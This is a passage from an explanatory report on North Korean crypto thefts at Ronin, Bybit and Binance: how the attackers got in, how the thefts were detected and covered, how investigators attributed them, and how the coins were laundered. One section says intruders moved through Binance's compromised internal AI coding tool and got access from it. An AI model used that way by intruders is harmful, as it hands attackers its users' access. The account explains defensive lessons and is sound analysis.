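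White, writing the day after the announcement, found this hard to believe. Either the company had failed to notice the loss of $625 million for six days, or it had known and let customers keep depositing money into an empty bridge. The post-mortem's admission supports the first explanation. According to Forta, customers put several thousand more ether at risk during those days.

The two transfers were visible on Ethereum's public ledger. Forta found that its general-purpose alerts had fired from 13:46 UTC on the day of the theft, though it concedes that such alerts are often false alarms. Academic researchers later tested a more specific check, which compares what leaves a bridge on one chain with what customers returned on the other. *XChainWatcher* (2024) examines 25,470 withdrawals from the Ronin bridge and identifies two with no matching event on Ronin, which were the two transfers in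 the theft. A similar program described in *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024) flagged both among more than three million bridge transactions. The researchers knew what to look for, unlike Sky Mavis in March 2022, but an alert for any withdrawal above $10 million would have been enough to detect the theft.

The hackers had six undisturbed days after the theft and, unlike at Bangladesh Bank, needed no software to hide it. They probably hadn't expected this much time, since they hurried to get rid of the one asset that an issuer could freeze. They also made little use of the time. When Sky Mavis announced the theft, most of the ether was still at the address that had received it, and about 150,000 ether remained there in mid-April, when the FBI named Lazarus and the US Treasury sanctioned the address, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Authorities link Axie Infinity hack to North Korean Lazarus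 hacking group*. The thieves could leave it in full view because nobody could freeze ether at that address.

### Who bore the loss

Sky Mavis closed the bridge on 29 March and promised to repay its users. The immediate harm to players was that they could not withdraw their money. Catherine Flick, a researcher at De Montfort University, told Servando and Nicolle that even a few days' delay could keep someone from feeding a family or paying bills, and that this mattered far more than a dip in an investor's portfolio.

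In early April the company raised $150 million from investors led by Binance, the exchange that North Korea's hackers robbed four years later. Binance also gave players a way to withdraw their ether while the bridge was shut. The bridge reopened on 28 June, after three months and three audits. The reopening notice from Ronin shows who covered the missing ether:

| Ether | Who covered it |
|---|---|
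| 46,000 | Axie Infinity and the founding team, through Binance from April |
| 71,600 | Sky Mavis, by the reopening in June |
| 56,000 | nobody; it belonged to the Axie DAO's treasury |

Sky Mavis also replaced the 25.5 million USDC. Users got back as much ether as they had held, but for those who waited for the bridge to reopen, it was worth little more than a third of its earlier price. The price drop made reimbursement much cheaper for Sky Mavis. The 71,600 ether and the USDC were together worth about $237 million on the day of the theft but about $104 million in late June, less than the company had raised. The company has not said when it bought the ether.

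The Axie DAO, whose old permission had supplied the fifth signature, bore the lasting loss. Its missing ether was worth about $166 million on the day of the theft. In July 2025 the DAO held 2,600 ether in its treasury and was still waiting for about $46 million in recovered assets, according to Axie Infinity's *The Next Chapter of Axie Governance*.

### What Sky Mavis changed

Aleksander Larsen, Sky Mavis's chief operating officer, accepted responsibility and said the company had been growing too fast (CoinDesk, *Axie Infinity Builder Takes ‘Full Responsibility’ for $625M Ronin Hack, Exec Says*, 2022). Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine signatures on the day it discovered the theft, and later to ten of eleven. It replaced its validators, brought in outside security firms to watch its systems and told staff to use separate devices for work.

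The reopened bridge also had stricter rules for larger withdrawals. Ordinary withdrawals needed signatures from 70% of validators, and those of $1 million or more needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed a human review, which could take seven days. Both of the thieves' withdrawals would have needed this review. Sky Mavis had in effect added the kind of hold that saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money. Withdrawals below $10 million could not exceed a combined $50 million a day unless an administrator reset the limit.

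A daily limit caps the total theft only if someone notices it and stops the bridge. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate the maximum theft as the initial allowance plus the daily refill multiplied by the number of days until the operator stops the bridge. With an allowance of $1 million, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, they calculate that Ronin would have lost $1.04 million. With the actual delay of six days, the loss would have been about $7 million, but the same limit would also have blocked the honest customer who wanted to withdraw 5,000 ether. Under Ronin's actual limit of $50 million a day, the thieves could have taken up to $350 million in six unnoticed days if they had kept each withdrawal below $10 million and had enough signatures.

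In August 2024 hackers breached the bridge again and took about $11.8 million, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). The team paused the bridge roughly 40 minutes after the first malicious transaction. The hackers were white hats, who look for flaws without meaning to keep the money, and they returned all of it for a $500,000 reward.

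## The Bybit theft of 2025 and the Binance theft of 2026

At Ronin, the hackers got all five signatures by breaking into one company. Bybit and Binance had guarded their signing more carefully, so the hackers got the exchanges' own signers to approve transactions the hackers had written. They stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit on 21 February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI attributes both thefts to TraderTraitor.

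### A developer at Bybit's supplier

Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet built with software from Safe, a company whose wallets need approval from several owners. The wallet was a contract on Ethereum, and its owners used Safe's website to prepare, review and sign transfers. Bybit therefore relied on a web page that another company maintained, even though it kept its keys offline.

Safe published preliminary findings with the security firm Mandiant in March 2025. According to the findings, the hackers compromised a Safe developer's Mac on 4 February. A software project in the laptop's downloads folder, apparently a stock-market simulator, had contacted a server linked to the hackers. The investigators suspected that someone had tricked the developer into running it.

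The developer was one of the few people with high-level access to Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the website. Logging in required a password and a second proof of identity. The hackers bypassed the second step by stealing session tokens, the temporary credentials a computer holds after its user logs in. The tokens expired within 12 hours, which helps explain why the hackers worked during the developer's working hours.

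On 19 February the hackers replaced a JavaScript file, which contains code that a web page runs in the visitor's browser. Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit hired, found copies of the altered file saved by the signers' browsers. A public web archive had also saved a copy. The altered code acted only when the visitor was using Bybit's wallet or one other address, which Sygnia thought the hackers had probably used for testing. Safe's other customers would therefore have noticed nothing unusual.

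### What Bybit's signers approved

Two days later, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer from the cold wallet to a wallet used for daily business. The web page displayed the transfer they expected, but the altered code sent them a different transaction to sign. Three people signed it with hardware devices, which keep a key off the internet and display some details of each transaction, though these were technical and hard to read. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, later said he had not fully checked what his device displayed.

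The transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet without moving any coins. A Safe wallet consists of a small contract that holds the coins and a standard program with the rules for releasing them. The contract stores the program's address, and the hidden transaction replaced it with the address of a program the hackers had written. The change took effect at 14:13 UTC, and from then on the hackers could empty the wallet without any more signatures. Within minutes they took about 401,000 ether and 113,000 tokens that represent ether on deposit elsewhere. Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft* reports that the security firm CertiK ranked this as by far the largest North Korean crypto theft up to that point.

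About two minutes after the transaction went through, the hackers put a clean file back on Safe's website. This was too late to hide their method, because the signers' computers still held the malicious one.

Sygnia's interim report found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. In a statement on 26 February, Safe admitted that the hackers had come in through a developer's machine, but stressed that outside researchers had found no flaw in its contracts or source code. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, complained that the statement was vague and asked how the hackers had got past several signers' hardware devices. The devices worked, but signers who cannot read a transaction on the device have to trust the web page. Bybit had no independent check on that page for a wallet holding $1.5 billion, so it shares the blame with Safe.

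### How Bybit stayed solvent

Zhou announced within hours that Bybit could cover the loss even if it recovered nothing. The theft amounted to about 7% of the roughly $20 billion in customers' assets that the exchange held. Bybit left withdrawals open, and customers took out about $4 billion. In the first ten hours, it received more than 350,000 withdrawal requests and completed nearly all of them.

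Bybit's immediate problem was a shortage of ether. It took large deposits, bought ether on the market and borrowed from other companies, including 40,000 ether from Bitget, a rival exchange. On 24 February Zhou said Bybit had closed the gap, and the auditing firm Hacken confirmed that its reserves again covered customers' balances. Because such a check counts borrowed coins, it showed that Bybit could pay its customers, but not how much of the loss the company had yet to absorb.

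### Five months of attempts on Binance

Binance's first explanation, *Security Incident Update*, appeared within hours of the theft and blamed one engineer's laptop. The company published a fuller post-mortem on 3 November. Its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, now said that the theft had not resulted from "one mistake or one breach", according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that the post-mortem is preliminary and that Binance withheld some technical details so that other attackers could not use them. Almost everything known about the months before the theft comes from Binance, which has an interest in making the attack look hard to stop.

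Binance says the campaign began in June. An engineer on its wallet team, trying to set up an AI coding assistant, downloaded a tampered tool he had found through a search engine, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) identifies the tool as a fake version of Homebrew, a common program for installing other software. Binance's security team noticed the malware, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

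In September someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company used a genuine recruitment platform to contact another Binance engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer had several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then received a programming test to download. When the engineer set up the test, hidden malware ran, replaced legitimate developer software and connected the computer to the hackers' server. Greig reports that Binance's security software missed the malware and that the hackers then removed traces of the break-in.

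The Block's anonymous sources described a very similar approach to a Sky Mavis engineer in 2022, though Sky Mavis never confirmed their account. Binance has confirmed the approach described here.

It is less certain that the June break-in led to the September one. Binance's account suggests the hackers used what they had learned about the team to choose their next target. But they could also have found a wallet engineer through a professional networking site, especially if the engineer was looking for work. If the two break-ins were unrelated, the successful operation took less than two months.

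Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, more than one a week. According to Greig, the hackers used fake job interviews, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software. If 57 attempts failed and one succeeded, Binance's defences worked 98% of the time, yet it still suffered the largest crypto theft on record. The true rate may be lower, because Binance can count only the attempts it noticed. The hackers lose some time and a false identity when an attempt fails, so they can keep trying.

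### The role of Binance's AI tool

On 20 October the hackers moved from the engineer's computer to the systems of two wallet developers, partly through an AI tool that Binance used internally. Along the way they found a token for deploying containers, the packages in which companies run programs on their servers. With it, they could run their own code inside Binance.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and says it has since rebuilt the tool. The published accounts leave the tool's exact role unclear. The attackers may have given it instructions, altered it, or used its existing access. All three are plausible because an AI tool for programmers must be able to read code and run commands to be useful, so an intruder who controls one can do much of what its users can do.

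The coding assistant in the June incident was apparently a different product, and the hackers used it only as bait. Constantin notes warnings from security experts that such groups may be using AI to carry out thefts. Binance did not mention the attackers using AI in its summary of their techniques.

### The outflow on 29 October

An exchange's hot wallets have to pay out at any hour without a person approving each payment. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the main wallet in the Binance theft, which outsiders call Binance 14, had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. Binance's signing service approved such payments automatically. On 29 October the hackers used the stolen credentials to start a container whose script sent the service their own requests.

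Radar Digital takes the first and last times of the theft from the post-mortem. The times in between come from two readings of the public ledgers, Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* and an analysis by the security firm Blockaid that appears in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, leave five hot wallets |
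| 20:20 | a transaction gives the hackers' contract control of Binance 14 |
| 20:24 | a single command takes 167,464 ether, 1.6 billion USDT (a dollar stablecoin) and dozens of other tokens from Binance 14 |
| by 20:26 | Blockaid's monitoring system raises an alert |
| by 20:36 | ten more hot wallets on four blockchains send coins to the same address |
| 23:56 | the last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
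| 00:10 on 30 October | Binance finishes revoking the hackers' control of one wallet |

The XRP was worth about $300 million. Greig puts the first group of transfers at almost $400 million. These transfers alerted Binance, but $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after its staff had begun to investigate. Blockaid estimates that the 20:24 command took about $2.5 billion. Ether and USDT account for about $2 billion of that, and other tokens make up the rest.

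The order of events in Greig's account suggests that the bitcoin left before 20:24. If so, the hackers had taken about $4.3 billion within 19 minutes of the first transfer, just over two thirds of the $6.34 billion in Binance's post-mortem. This fits TRM's statement that most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

The other $2 billion or so came from the remaining wallets and from later transfers. Blockaid says the hackers also used their control of Binance 14 to empty a custody account that Binance held in a separate contract. The theft continued for three and a half hours after the 20:24 command, though the last transfer was worth only about $7 million.

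### Why Binance could not revoke access in time

The hackers gained control of Binance 14 through EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025. Before then, as Donnelly explains, each signature from a simple wallet authorised one payment. Under EIP-7702, the owner can sign an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the wallet. The code can then move the wallet's assets according to its own rules. Honest owners can use this to make several payments at once.

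The hackers had prepared a "sweeper" contract, which collects everything in a wallet and sends it elsewhere. The signing service gave them a valid authorisation to attach it to Binance 14. Onchain Diary found 50 signed authorisations in the 20:20 transaction. Greig reports that the hackers used "other mechanisms" for 50 further transactions, which may be the same 50. In *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, Tomlin (2026) finds that the hackers used the feature on at least one Ethereum address and made ordinary transfers from others.

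Binance responded to the unusual transfers by suspending withdrawals. This stopped payments through its normal withdrawal system, but the hackers' contract could now move coins without that system or any further signatures from Binance. Shutting the hackers out of the signing service would therefore not have protected the Binance 14 wallet either. Binance had to replace the hackers' authorisation by signing a new one.

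According to Radar Digital, Binance used distributed signing, in which several systems take part in producing a signature. No single machine holds a complete key, which protects against theft but also meant that nobody at Binance could take a key and cancel the authorisation at once. The company had to devise a procedure while the theft was still going on, and it cancelled the authorisation for one wallet just over four hours after the first transfers.

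Slow revocation explains why the theft lasted so long, but only part of why it was so large. Bitcoin and XRP have no revocation feature, so slow revocation cannot account for the roughly $1.7 billion stolen in those currencies. A faster procedure would not have saved most of the money in Binance 14 either, because the hackers emptied it four minutes after taking control. On the figures above, quicker revocation could have saved at most about $2 billion. Most of the loss came from the signing service, which approved enormous transfers and a change of control, and no limit or human check stopped them.

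### Did anyone steal a key?

According to Blockaid's analysis, the hackers had a copy of Binance 14's private key. Binance said on 30 October that it had found no evidence that any wallet's key had leaked. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attacker might have "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

The blockchain records don't show whether the hackers stole keys or misused Binance's signing service, because the signatures would look the same either way. Binance's version is more likely. The company can examine its own servers, while Blockaid worked from public transactions within hours of the theft. The hackers also took coins from at least sixteen wallets on several blockchains. They would probably have needed many stolen keys to do that, but one signing service could have approved all the transfers. The outside security firm that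 Binance hired has not yet confirmed the company's version.

### How Binance covered its loss

Binance promised to repay everything from its emergency fund and its own money. The fund held $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026), so the company had to find more than $5 billion elsewhere, at least until it recovered some of the stolen coins. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the missing assets by 31 October, but that figure does not measure how much the company had left.

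By 2 November customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). This was slightly more than customers had withdrawn from Bybit, although Binance is the larger exchange and had lost four times as much. Bybit could keep withdrawals open because the break-in was at its supplier. Binance had to rebuild its payment systems, and it restored services gradually. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that Binance announced on 26 November that withdrawals were working again, except on a few networks under maintenance.

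Binance has also replaced the compromised devices, restricted what staff devices can do and tightened the controls on its wallet services. It now uses AI more widely to look for unusual behaviour. The tighter wallet controls matter most, because they could limit the damage even if the company does not notice an intruder.

### Quiet preparation, open theft

The two thefts follow a pattern that was already visible at Bangladesh Bank and Ronin:

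| Theft | Preparation | Main theft | Victim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | about a year | one evening | after about a day and a half |
| Ronin, 2022 | under 12 weeks, if The Block's sources are right | two transactions | after six days |
| Bybit, 2025 | 17 days | minutes | within about an hour |
| Binance, 2026 | under two months, or nearly five if it began in June | about 20 minutes for most of the money | within minutes |

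The hackers depend on secrecy until they can move money, but once the transfers begin, speed protects them better. At Bangladesh Bank they wrote software to hide the loss from the bank's staff. They made no such effort at Bybit or Binance, where anyone could see the transfers on a public ledger.

The attackers tried to hide how they had got in by restoring the clean file on Safe's website and erasing traces from the Binance engineer's computer. The victims would notice the loss anyway, but hiding the method could slow an investigation and allow the attackers to use it again on someone else.

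The hackers took $6.3 billion even though a theft that large was certain to start a worldwide search for them. Small false payments might have gone unnoticed for a while among Binance 14's millions of real ones. But, as at Bangladesh Bank, a slower theft would have given the victim more chances to find the intruders, and it would probably have brought in far less.

The table leaves out the break-ins that victims stopped early, such as the one at Binance in June, so it makes the hackers look stealthier than they are.

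### What could have stopped the two thefts

The hackers used a false web page to deceive the people who approved a transfer at Bybit. Binance relied on a program instead of people, and the hackers sent it false requests. Adding human approval at Binance would have helped only if the approvers could see what the service was actually signing.

At both exchanges, the hackers also obtained a signature that changed who controlled a wallet. Bybit's signers replaced their wallet's program, and Binance's service attached a new program to Binance 14. Limits on payment size could have missed both changes, because neither was itself a payment. A rule against such changes would have stopped the Bybit theft as the hackers had planned it. At Binance, the rule would have blocked the 20:24 command, but the hackers could still have used ordinary transfers, as they did with other wallets. Binance would also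 have needed payment limits.

Binance had some warning. The Bybit theft had happened 20 months earlier, and Donnelly writes that Bitget, which had lent Bybit ether in 2025, lost $387 million "the same way" in September 2026, about five weeks before the Binance theft. It is uncertain how much other exchanges knew about Bitget's case by late October, when the hackers were already inside Binance or close to it.

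Keeping less money in hot wallets would have reduced Binance's loss even if no one had detected the hackers. One hot wallet, Binance 14, held about $2.5 billion. But an exchange with smaller hot wallets must refill them from cold storage more often, and the hackers robbed Bybit during a routine transfer out of cold storage.

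## How investigators named North Korea, and how fast

To attribute a theft to North Korea, investigators have to show that a particular group of hackers carried it out and that the group works for the state. Most technical evidence helps only with the first step, by showing that the same hackers attacked more than one victim. Evidence of who employs the hackers is rarer, but investigators need to find it only once. After that, they can attribute to North Korea any theft they tie to the group.

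### What each kind of evidence can prove

Malware can contain clues to who wrote it. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into the machine code that computers run. Someone who has only the machine code can change a few bytes, but would find it very hard to extract a whole function and build it into a new program. If the same unusual function appears in two attacks, the programmers probably had access to the same source code. But Shields concedes that they may have shared or sold it, so the code alone doesn't show who carried out the attacks.

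Email accounts and servers can help investigators identify the individual hackers. Providers record which devices and internet addresses log in to each account. If one laptop opened both the account that wrote to a film studio and the account that wrote to a bank, the same person or close colleagues probably used both. An internet address also points to a place, but hackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so a single log-in from Pyongyang would prove little compared with several years of them.

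Working habits, such as approaching engineers with fake job offers, are the easiest clue to forge. *TraderTraitor* (FBI, CISA and Treasury, 2022) publicly profiles the group, so anyone can read about its methods and imitate them.

In cryptocurrency thefts, investigators can also trace the stolen coins. On 22 February 2025, the day after the Bybit theft, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT reported that coins from Bybit had mixed with coins from the Phemex theft a month earlier. Whoever spends both sets together must hold the keys to both. An impostor could frame North Korea by sending coins to its known addresses, but would lose those coins.

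The coin trail can mislead investigators, because a launderer with several clients could mix the coins of unrelated thieves. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says TraderTraitor quickly passes its coins to Chinese money launderers, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Coins combined within hours of a theft are therefore better evidence of a common thief than coins combined weeks later.

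### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

The fullest public example of such evidence is the complaint that Shields swore against Park Jin Hyok in 2018. The FBI had used about 100 search warrants, covering about 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries. Shields ties the Bangladesh Bank theft to the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which hackers stole films and confidential data and disabled thousands of the company's computers. He also ties it to the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malware locked files on computers around the world for ransom.

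The most direct link between the Sony and Bangladesh Bank hacks is an email account. Someone using it looked up an actor in *The Interview*, the Sony comedy about killing Kim Jong Un that provoked the attack on Sony, and saved contact details for two of the film's actors. On 29 January 2015 the same account sent Bangladesh Bank the job-application emails that Shields believes let the hackers in. Another account, in the name of Watson Henny, held the addresses of 37 people at the bank, as well as addresses at Mammoth Screen, a British company that was making a drama about a nuclear scientist imprisoned in North Korea. Someone also used one Facebook account to research Sony on 7 December 2014 and a Bangladesh Bank employee seven weeks later.

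The FBI also found variants of one backdoor at both Sony and Bangladesh Bank. Another program at the bank, which deleted the payment records, was set to erase itself at 6am on Saturday 6 February 2016, but staff had shut the server down on Friday, and the erasure failed after the restart. That failure was the only reason investigators could examine this infection. A companion program contained a function that overwrote a file with random data, gave it a random name and deleted it. The same function was in malware from banks in Vietnam and the Philippines. Private researchers said it had appeared only in tools linked to North Korea.

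The hackers' passwords are stronger evidence. They installed the second backdoor at Bangladesh Bank with a 24-character password. A foreign investigative agency had recovered a similar program from a separate hacking case, and the last 21 characters of its password were identical. Nobody had published either password at the time, so the match can't be a coincidence. But the link to North Korea depends on the agency being right about who was behind the other case, and Shields doesn't name the agency or give its evidence.

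One of the strongest links between WannaCry and the Sony hack is a piece of leftover code. An early version of WannaCry used a table of 75 values to disguise its traffic. All three samples of a backdoor from the Sony hack contained the same table but never used it. An imitator would have had no reason to copy an unused table. The programmers probably included it by mistake when they built several programs from one library.

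A hacked computer in Saudi Arabia links WannaCry to the Bangladesh Bank heist. In August 2015 the hackers used it to create an email account from which they wrote to Bangladeshi banks. In 2017 a program that spread a version of WannaCry received commands from the same computer. This would be weak evidence by itself, because the hackers had broken into the computer with a worm that guesses passwords, and others could have done the same.

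The time-zone clues are weaker still. An image that the hackers displayed on Sony's computers carried a timestamp nine hours ahead of Universal Time, which fits Pyongyang but also Seoul and Tokyo. Shields notes that WannaCry referred to the same time zone. But North Korea's clocks were half an hour behind that zone from 2015 to 2018, so when WannaCry spread in 2017, the clue fitted South Korea and Japan better.

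The evidence so far could describe one group without showing who employed it, so Shields relies partly on internet addresses to connect the group with the state. The hackers often hid behind other computers but sometimes connected directly from North Korea, which has a block of only 1,024 addresses registered in Pyongyang. Few North Koreans are allowed to use the open internet, and the authorities watch those who do, so hackers could hardly have worked from there for years without official approval. In the spring of 2015, a North Korean who had described himself as a former counsellor to Myanmar and Bangladesh also used the Watson Henny account to discuss shipments of goods to North Korea.

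The evidence of what Park himself did is less direct and much weaker than the evidence that North Koreans robbed Bangladesh Bank. He worked for Chosun Expo, which according to Shields was a front company that earned foreign currency for a state hacking organisation called Lab 110. One of the email accounts in Park's own name was the only account with access to an encrypted file stored under "Kim Hyon Woo", an alias the hackers used in attacks on Sony, Bangladesh Bank and others. But several people shared the hackers' accounts, and Shields allows that Park may not have been the only user of those in his own name. Shields accuses Park of belonging to the conspiracy, not of carrying out any particular step of the theft.

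### From 31 months to two days

The US government made its later accusations far more quickly:

| Theft | Date of theft | Public US accusation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | 4 February 2016 | 6 September 2018 | 31 months |
| Ronin | 23 March 2022 | 14 April 2022 | 22 days |
| Bybit | 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | 5 days |
| Binance | 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 2 days |

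The longest interval includes three months that were not spent gathering evidence. Shields filed the complaint on 8 June 2018, but the government did not make it public until 6 September, according to TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in WannaCry, Sony attacks* (2018). The filing came four days before Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore, so diplomacy may explain the delay. The Ronin figure includes the six days before Sky Mavis noticed the theft. The FBI named North Korea only 16 days after that.

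Private researchers often published their findings before the government did. In May 2016, three months after the Bangladesh Bank theft, BAE Systems published a follow-up on attribution. Shields cites it among several reports that found distinctive code shared between the malware at Bangladesh Bank and malware at other Asian banks. ZachXBT linked the Bybit theft to Lazarus on the day it happened. After the Binance theft, Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance* (2026) reported TRM Labs' accusation less than nine hours after the first transfer. TRM expressed "high confidence", while its competitor Chainalysis called TraderTraitor's involvement likely, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Private findings also came much sooner in the later cases, but the drop from three months to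 nine hours is far smaller than the government's drop from 31 months to two days.

The difference is partly due to what the government was publishing. In 2018 it charged a named person and set out its evidence in an affidavit of more than 170 pages. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) consisted of a few short paragraphs and about 50 Ethereum addresses that the FBI wanted companies to block. Such a warning is useful only while the thieves still have coins to move, so the FBI had a reason to hurry that prosecutors in the Bangladesh case lacked.

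Investigators also had less to prove for Bybit and Binance, because they needed only to recognise a group they already knew. By April 2022, the US agencies had profiled TraderTraitor as a state-sponsored group. The December 2024 *Alert* on the DMM Bitcoin theft, from the National Police Agency, FBI and DC3, described the group as part of Lazarus.

Ethereum's public ledger made attribution easier because anyone can follow stolen ether from the minute it moves, without a warrant. In the Bangladesh Bank case, much of the evidence was in private email accounts and on computers in many countries, and the FBI had to ask for it.

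The evidence fits poorly with another possible explanation for the shorter intervals, that the hackers had become careless. Their clearest mistakes, such as reusing passwords and email accounts, were early ones. At Binance, the attackers' tools erased themselves and their traces as they ran. *FBI Attributes Binance Heist to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that this has made the forensic work harder. Although the hackers were still hiding how they got in, the FBI named the group sooner than in any of the other three cases.

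Indifference to being named better explains how the hackers handled the coins than how quickly they were accused. They let the proceeds of the Bybit theft mix with those of the Phemex theft, which gave investigators a link that they could have delayed by keeping the two sets apart for longer. They may have thought that speed mattered more than the risk of being named. The timing of the accusations is weak evidence of what they thought, because investigators would probably have become faster even if the hackers had cared a great deal. The ledger is public, and the group was already well known.

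### What the short notices leave unproved

In its Bybit notice, the FBI accused North Korea but gave no evidence. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, and Muncaster report that its Binance notice followed the same pattern. The FBI blamed North Korea, predicted how the thieves would launder the coins and asked companies to block a list of addresses. The public cannot tell from the notice whether the FBI relied on intercepted messages, evidence from Binance's servers, the ledger or the judgement of private firms. The FBI may have good reasons to withhold its evidence, since publishing it would help the hackers avoid the same mistakes.

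TRM, Chainalysis and Binance also blame North Korea, but their findings are not fully independent because they study the same ledger and work with the same authorities. Binance would not name anyone the day after the theft, but it blamed North Korean hackers in its post-mortem on 3 November.

Past experience makes North Korea the obvious suspect in a very large theft. Investigators who expect to find it responsible will usually be right, but they may be slow to recognise an exception. Greig reports a Chainalysis estimate that North Korea is responsible for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. Most of that money was stolen from Binance, so the estimate depends on attributing that theft to North Korea and can't be used as evidence for the attribution.

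The attribution is still probably correct, because no published evidence points to anyone else and the fake job interview at Binance fits the group's earlier conduct. But outsiders can check much less of it than of the case Shields made in 2018, and the accusation over the largest of the four thefts has the least published evidence.

President Trump was more cautious than his investigators. He told reporters at a Halloween party, "We don't know if it's North Korea," but added that investigators might still establish that it was, according to ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026).

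### Why North Korea still denies it

North Korea has denied most of the attacks blamed on it, usually through its foreign ministry. On 3 November 2026 the denial came instead from Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and one of the most powerful people in the country. She called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation" and said the United States blindly linked North Korea to cybercrime whenever a major case occurred.

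Kim also hinted that the United States was behind the theft. She said Washington had announced that it would keep confiscated cryptocurrency as a strategic reserve, so people should look at who would end up with the coins. The argument is weak because seizing stolen property does not show that a government helped steal it. Kim addressed none of the technical evidence in the remarks that news agencies reported, though the FBI had published very little for her to answer.

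A denial from someone as senior as Kim, the leader's sister, suggests that being named does harm North Korea. An official at South Korea's unification ministry said it was her first statement on hacking accusations, and that Pyongyang seemed to be taking the matter seriously as the international fallout grew, according to Yonhap's *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). Pyongyang wants other countries to see it as a normal state, and on this reading it is trying to limit the harm to that image.

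A denial also takes very little effort, so a small benefit is enough to make it worthwhile. It can help North Korea even if nobody believes it. Trump had been trying to revive talks with Kim Jong Un, and a foreign leader who wants to meet Kim can more easily treat the theft as an open question if North Korea has never admitted it. An admission would also give prosecutors and victims evidence that they now have to assemble themselves.

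Kim's statement is therefore evidence that North Korea cares at least somewhat about being named. It is still compatible with accepted attribution, because the theft went ahead anyway. The regime may have found the reaction to a $6.3 billion theft worse than it was used to, or it may have cared more about its image while a summit was possible. Kim also warned that North Korea had "issues to reconsider" in light of American hostility, so she may have been using her reply to the accusation to pressure Washington too.

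## Laundering the money after being named

The hackers who robbed Ronin, Bybit and Binance ended up with coins that anyone could track on a public ledger. When the FBI named North Korea, the thieves and their helpers still had to convert most of those coins into dollars, yuan or goods, a job that casinos had done in Manila.

The MSMT divides the process into nine steps (Kim, 2025, *New Report Reveals the Alarming Reach of North Korea’s Crypto Hackers*). In short, launderers swap coins, split them among many addresses, move them to other blockchains, mix them with other people's coins and sell them to brokers, often repeating or reordering these steps. Investigators know most about the early steps, which the ledger records, and least about the sales, which mostly happen in private.

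### Getting rid of coins that an issuer can freeze

The thieves first try to swap any stablecoins for ether or bitcoin, because stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins. They usually use a decentralised exchange, a program that holds pools of different coins and trades automatically, with no staff to check the customer's identity or refuse the trade. But a large sale pushes the price down, so a thief in a hurry gets less.

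The Ronin thieves swapped their stablecoins long before anyone was looking for them, but at Binance the thieves were too slow to keep a large part of the haul from being frozen. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) quotes a Secret Service official as saying that investigators had identified and frozen stolen funds "within minutes of the hack". TRM Labs reports that by the next day stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council had frozen nearly $2.7 billion. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, and its council can make emergency changes to it. On such a network, even coins with no issuer may be open to freezing.

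### Splitting sums and crossing blockchains

The thieves also spread the coins across many addresses. Owen and També (2026) interviewed 25 people at exchanges, banks, tracing companies and public agencies for *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, a study for the British think tank RUSI. One interviewee described wallets that the hackers set up in advance to pass on incoming coins automatically. Another described bots that divide each sum among ten addresses, so four rounds would spread the coins from one address across 10,000.

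Splitting the coins reduces how much any one freeze can catch. According to Owen and També, the incident-response company ZeroShadow found that launderers split North Korean money into amounts as small as $30,000 for this reason. Moving the whole Bybit haul in pieces that size would take about 50,000 transactions. Tracing software can still follow all the pieces, because the ledger records every division.

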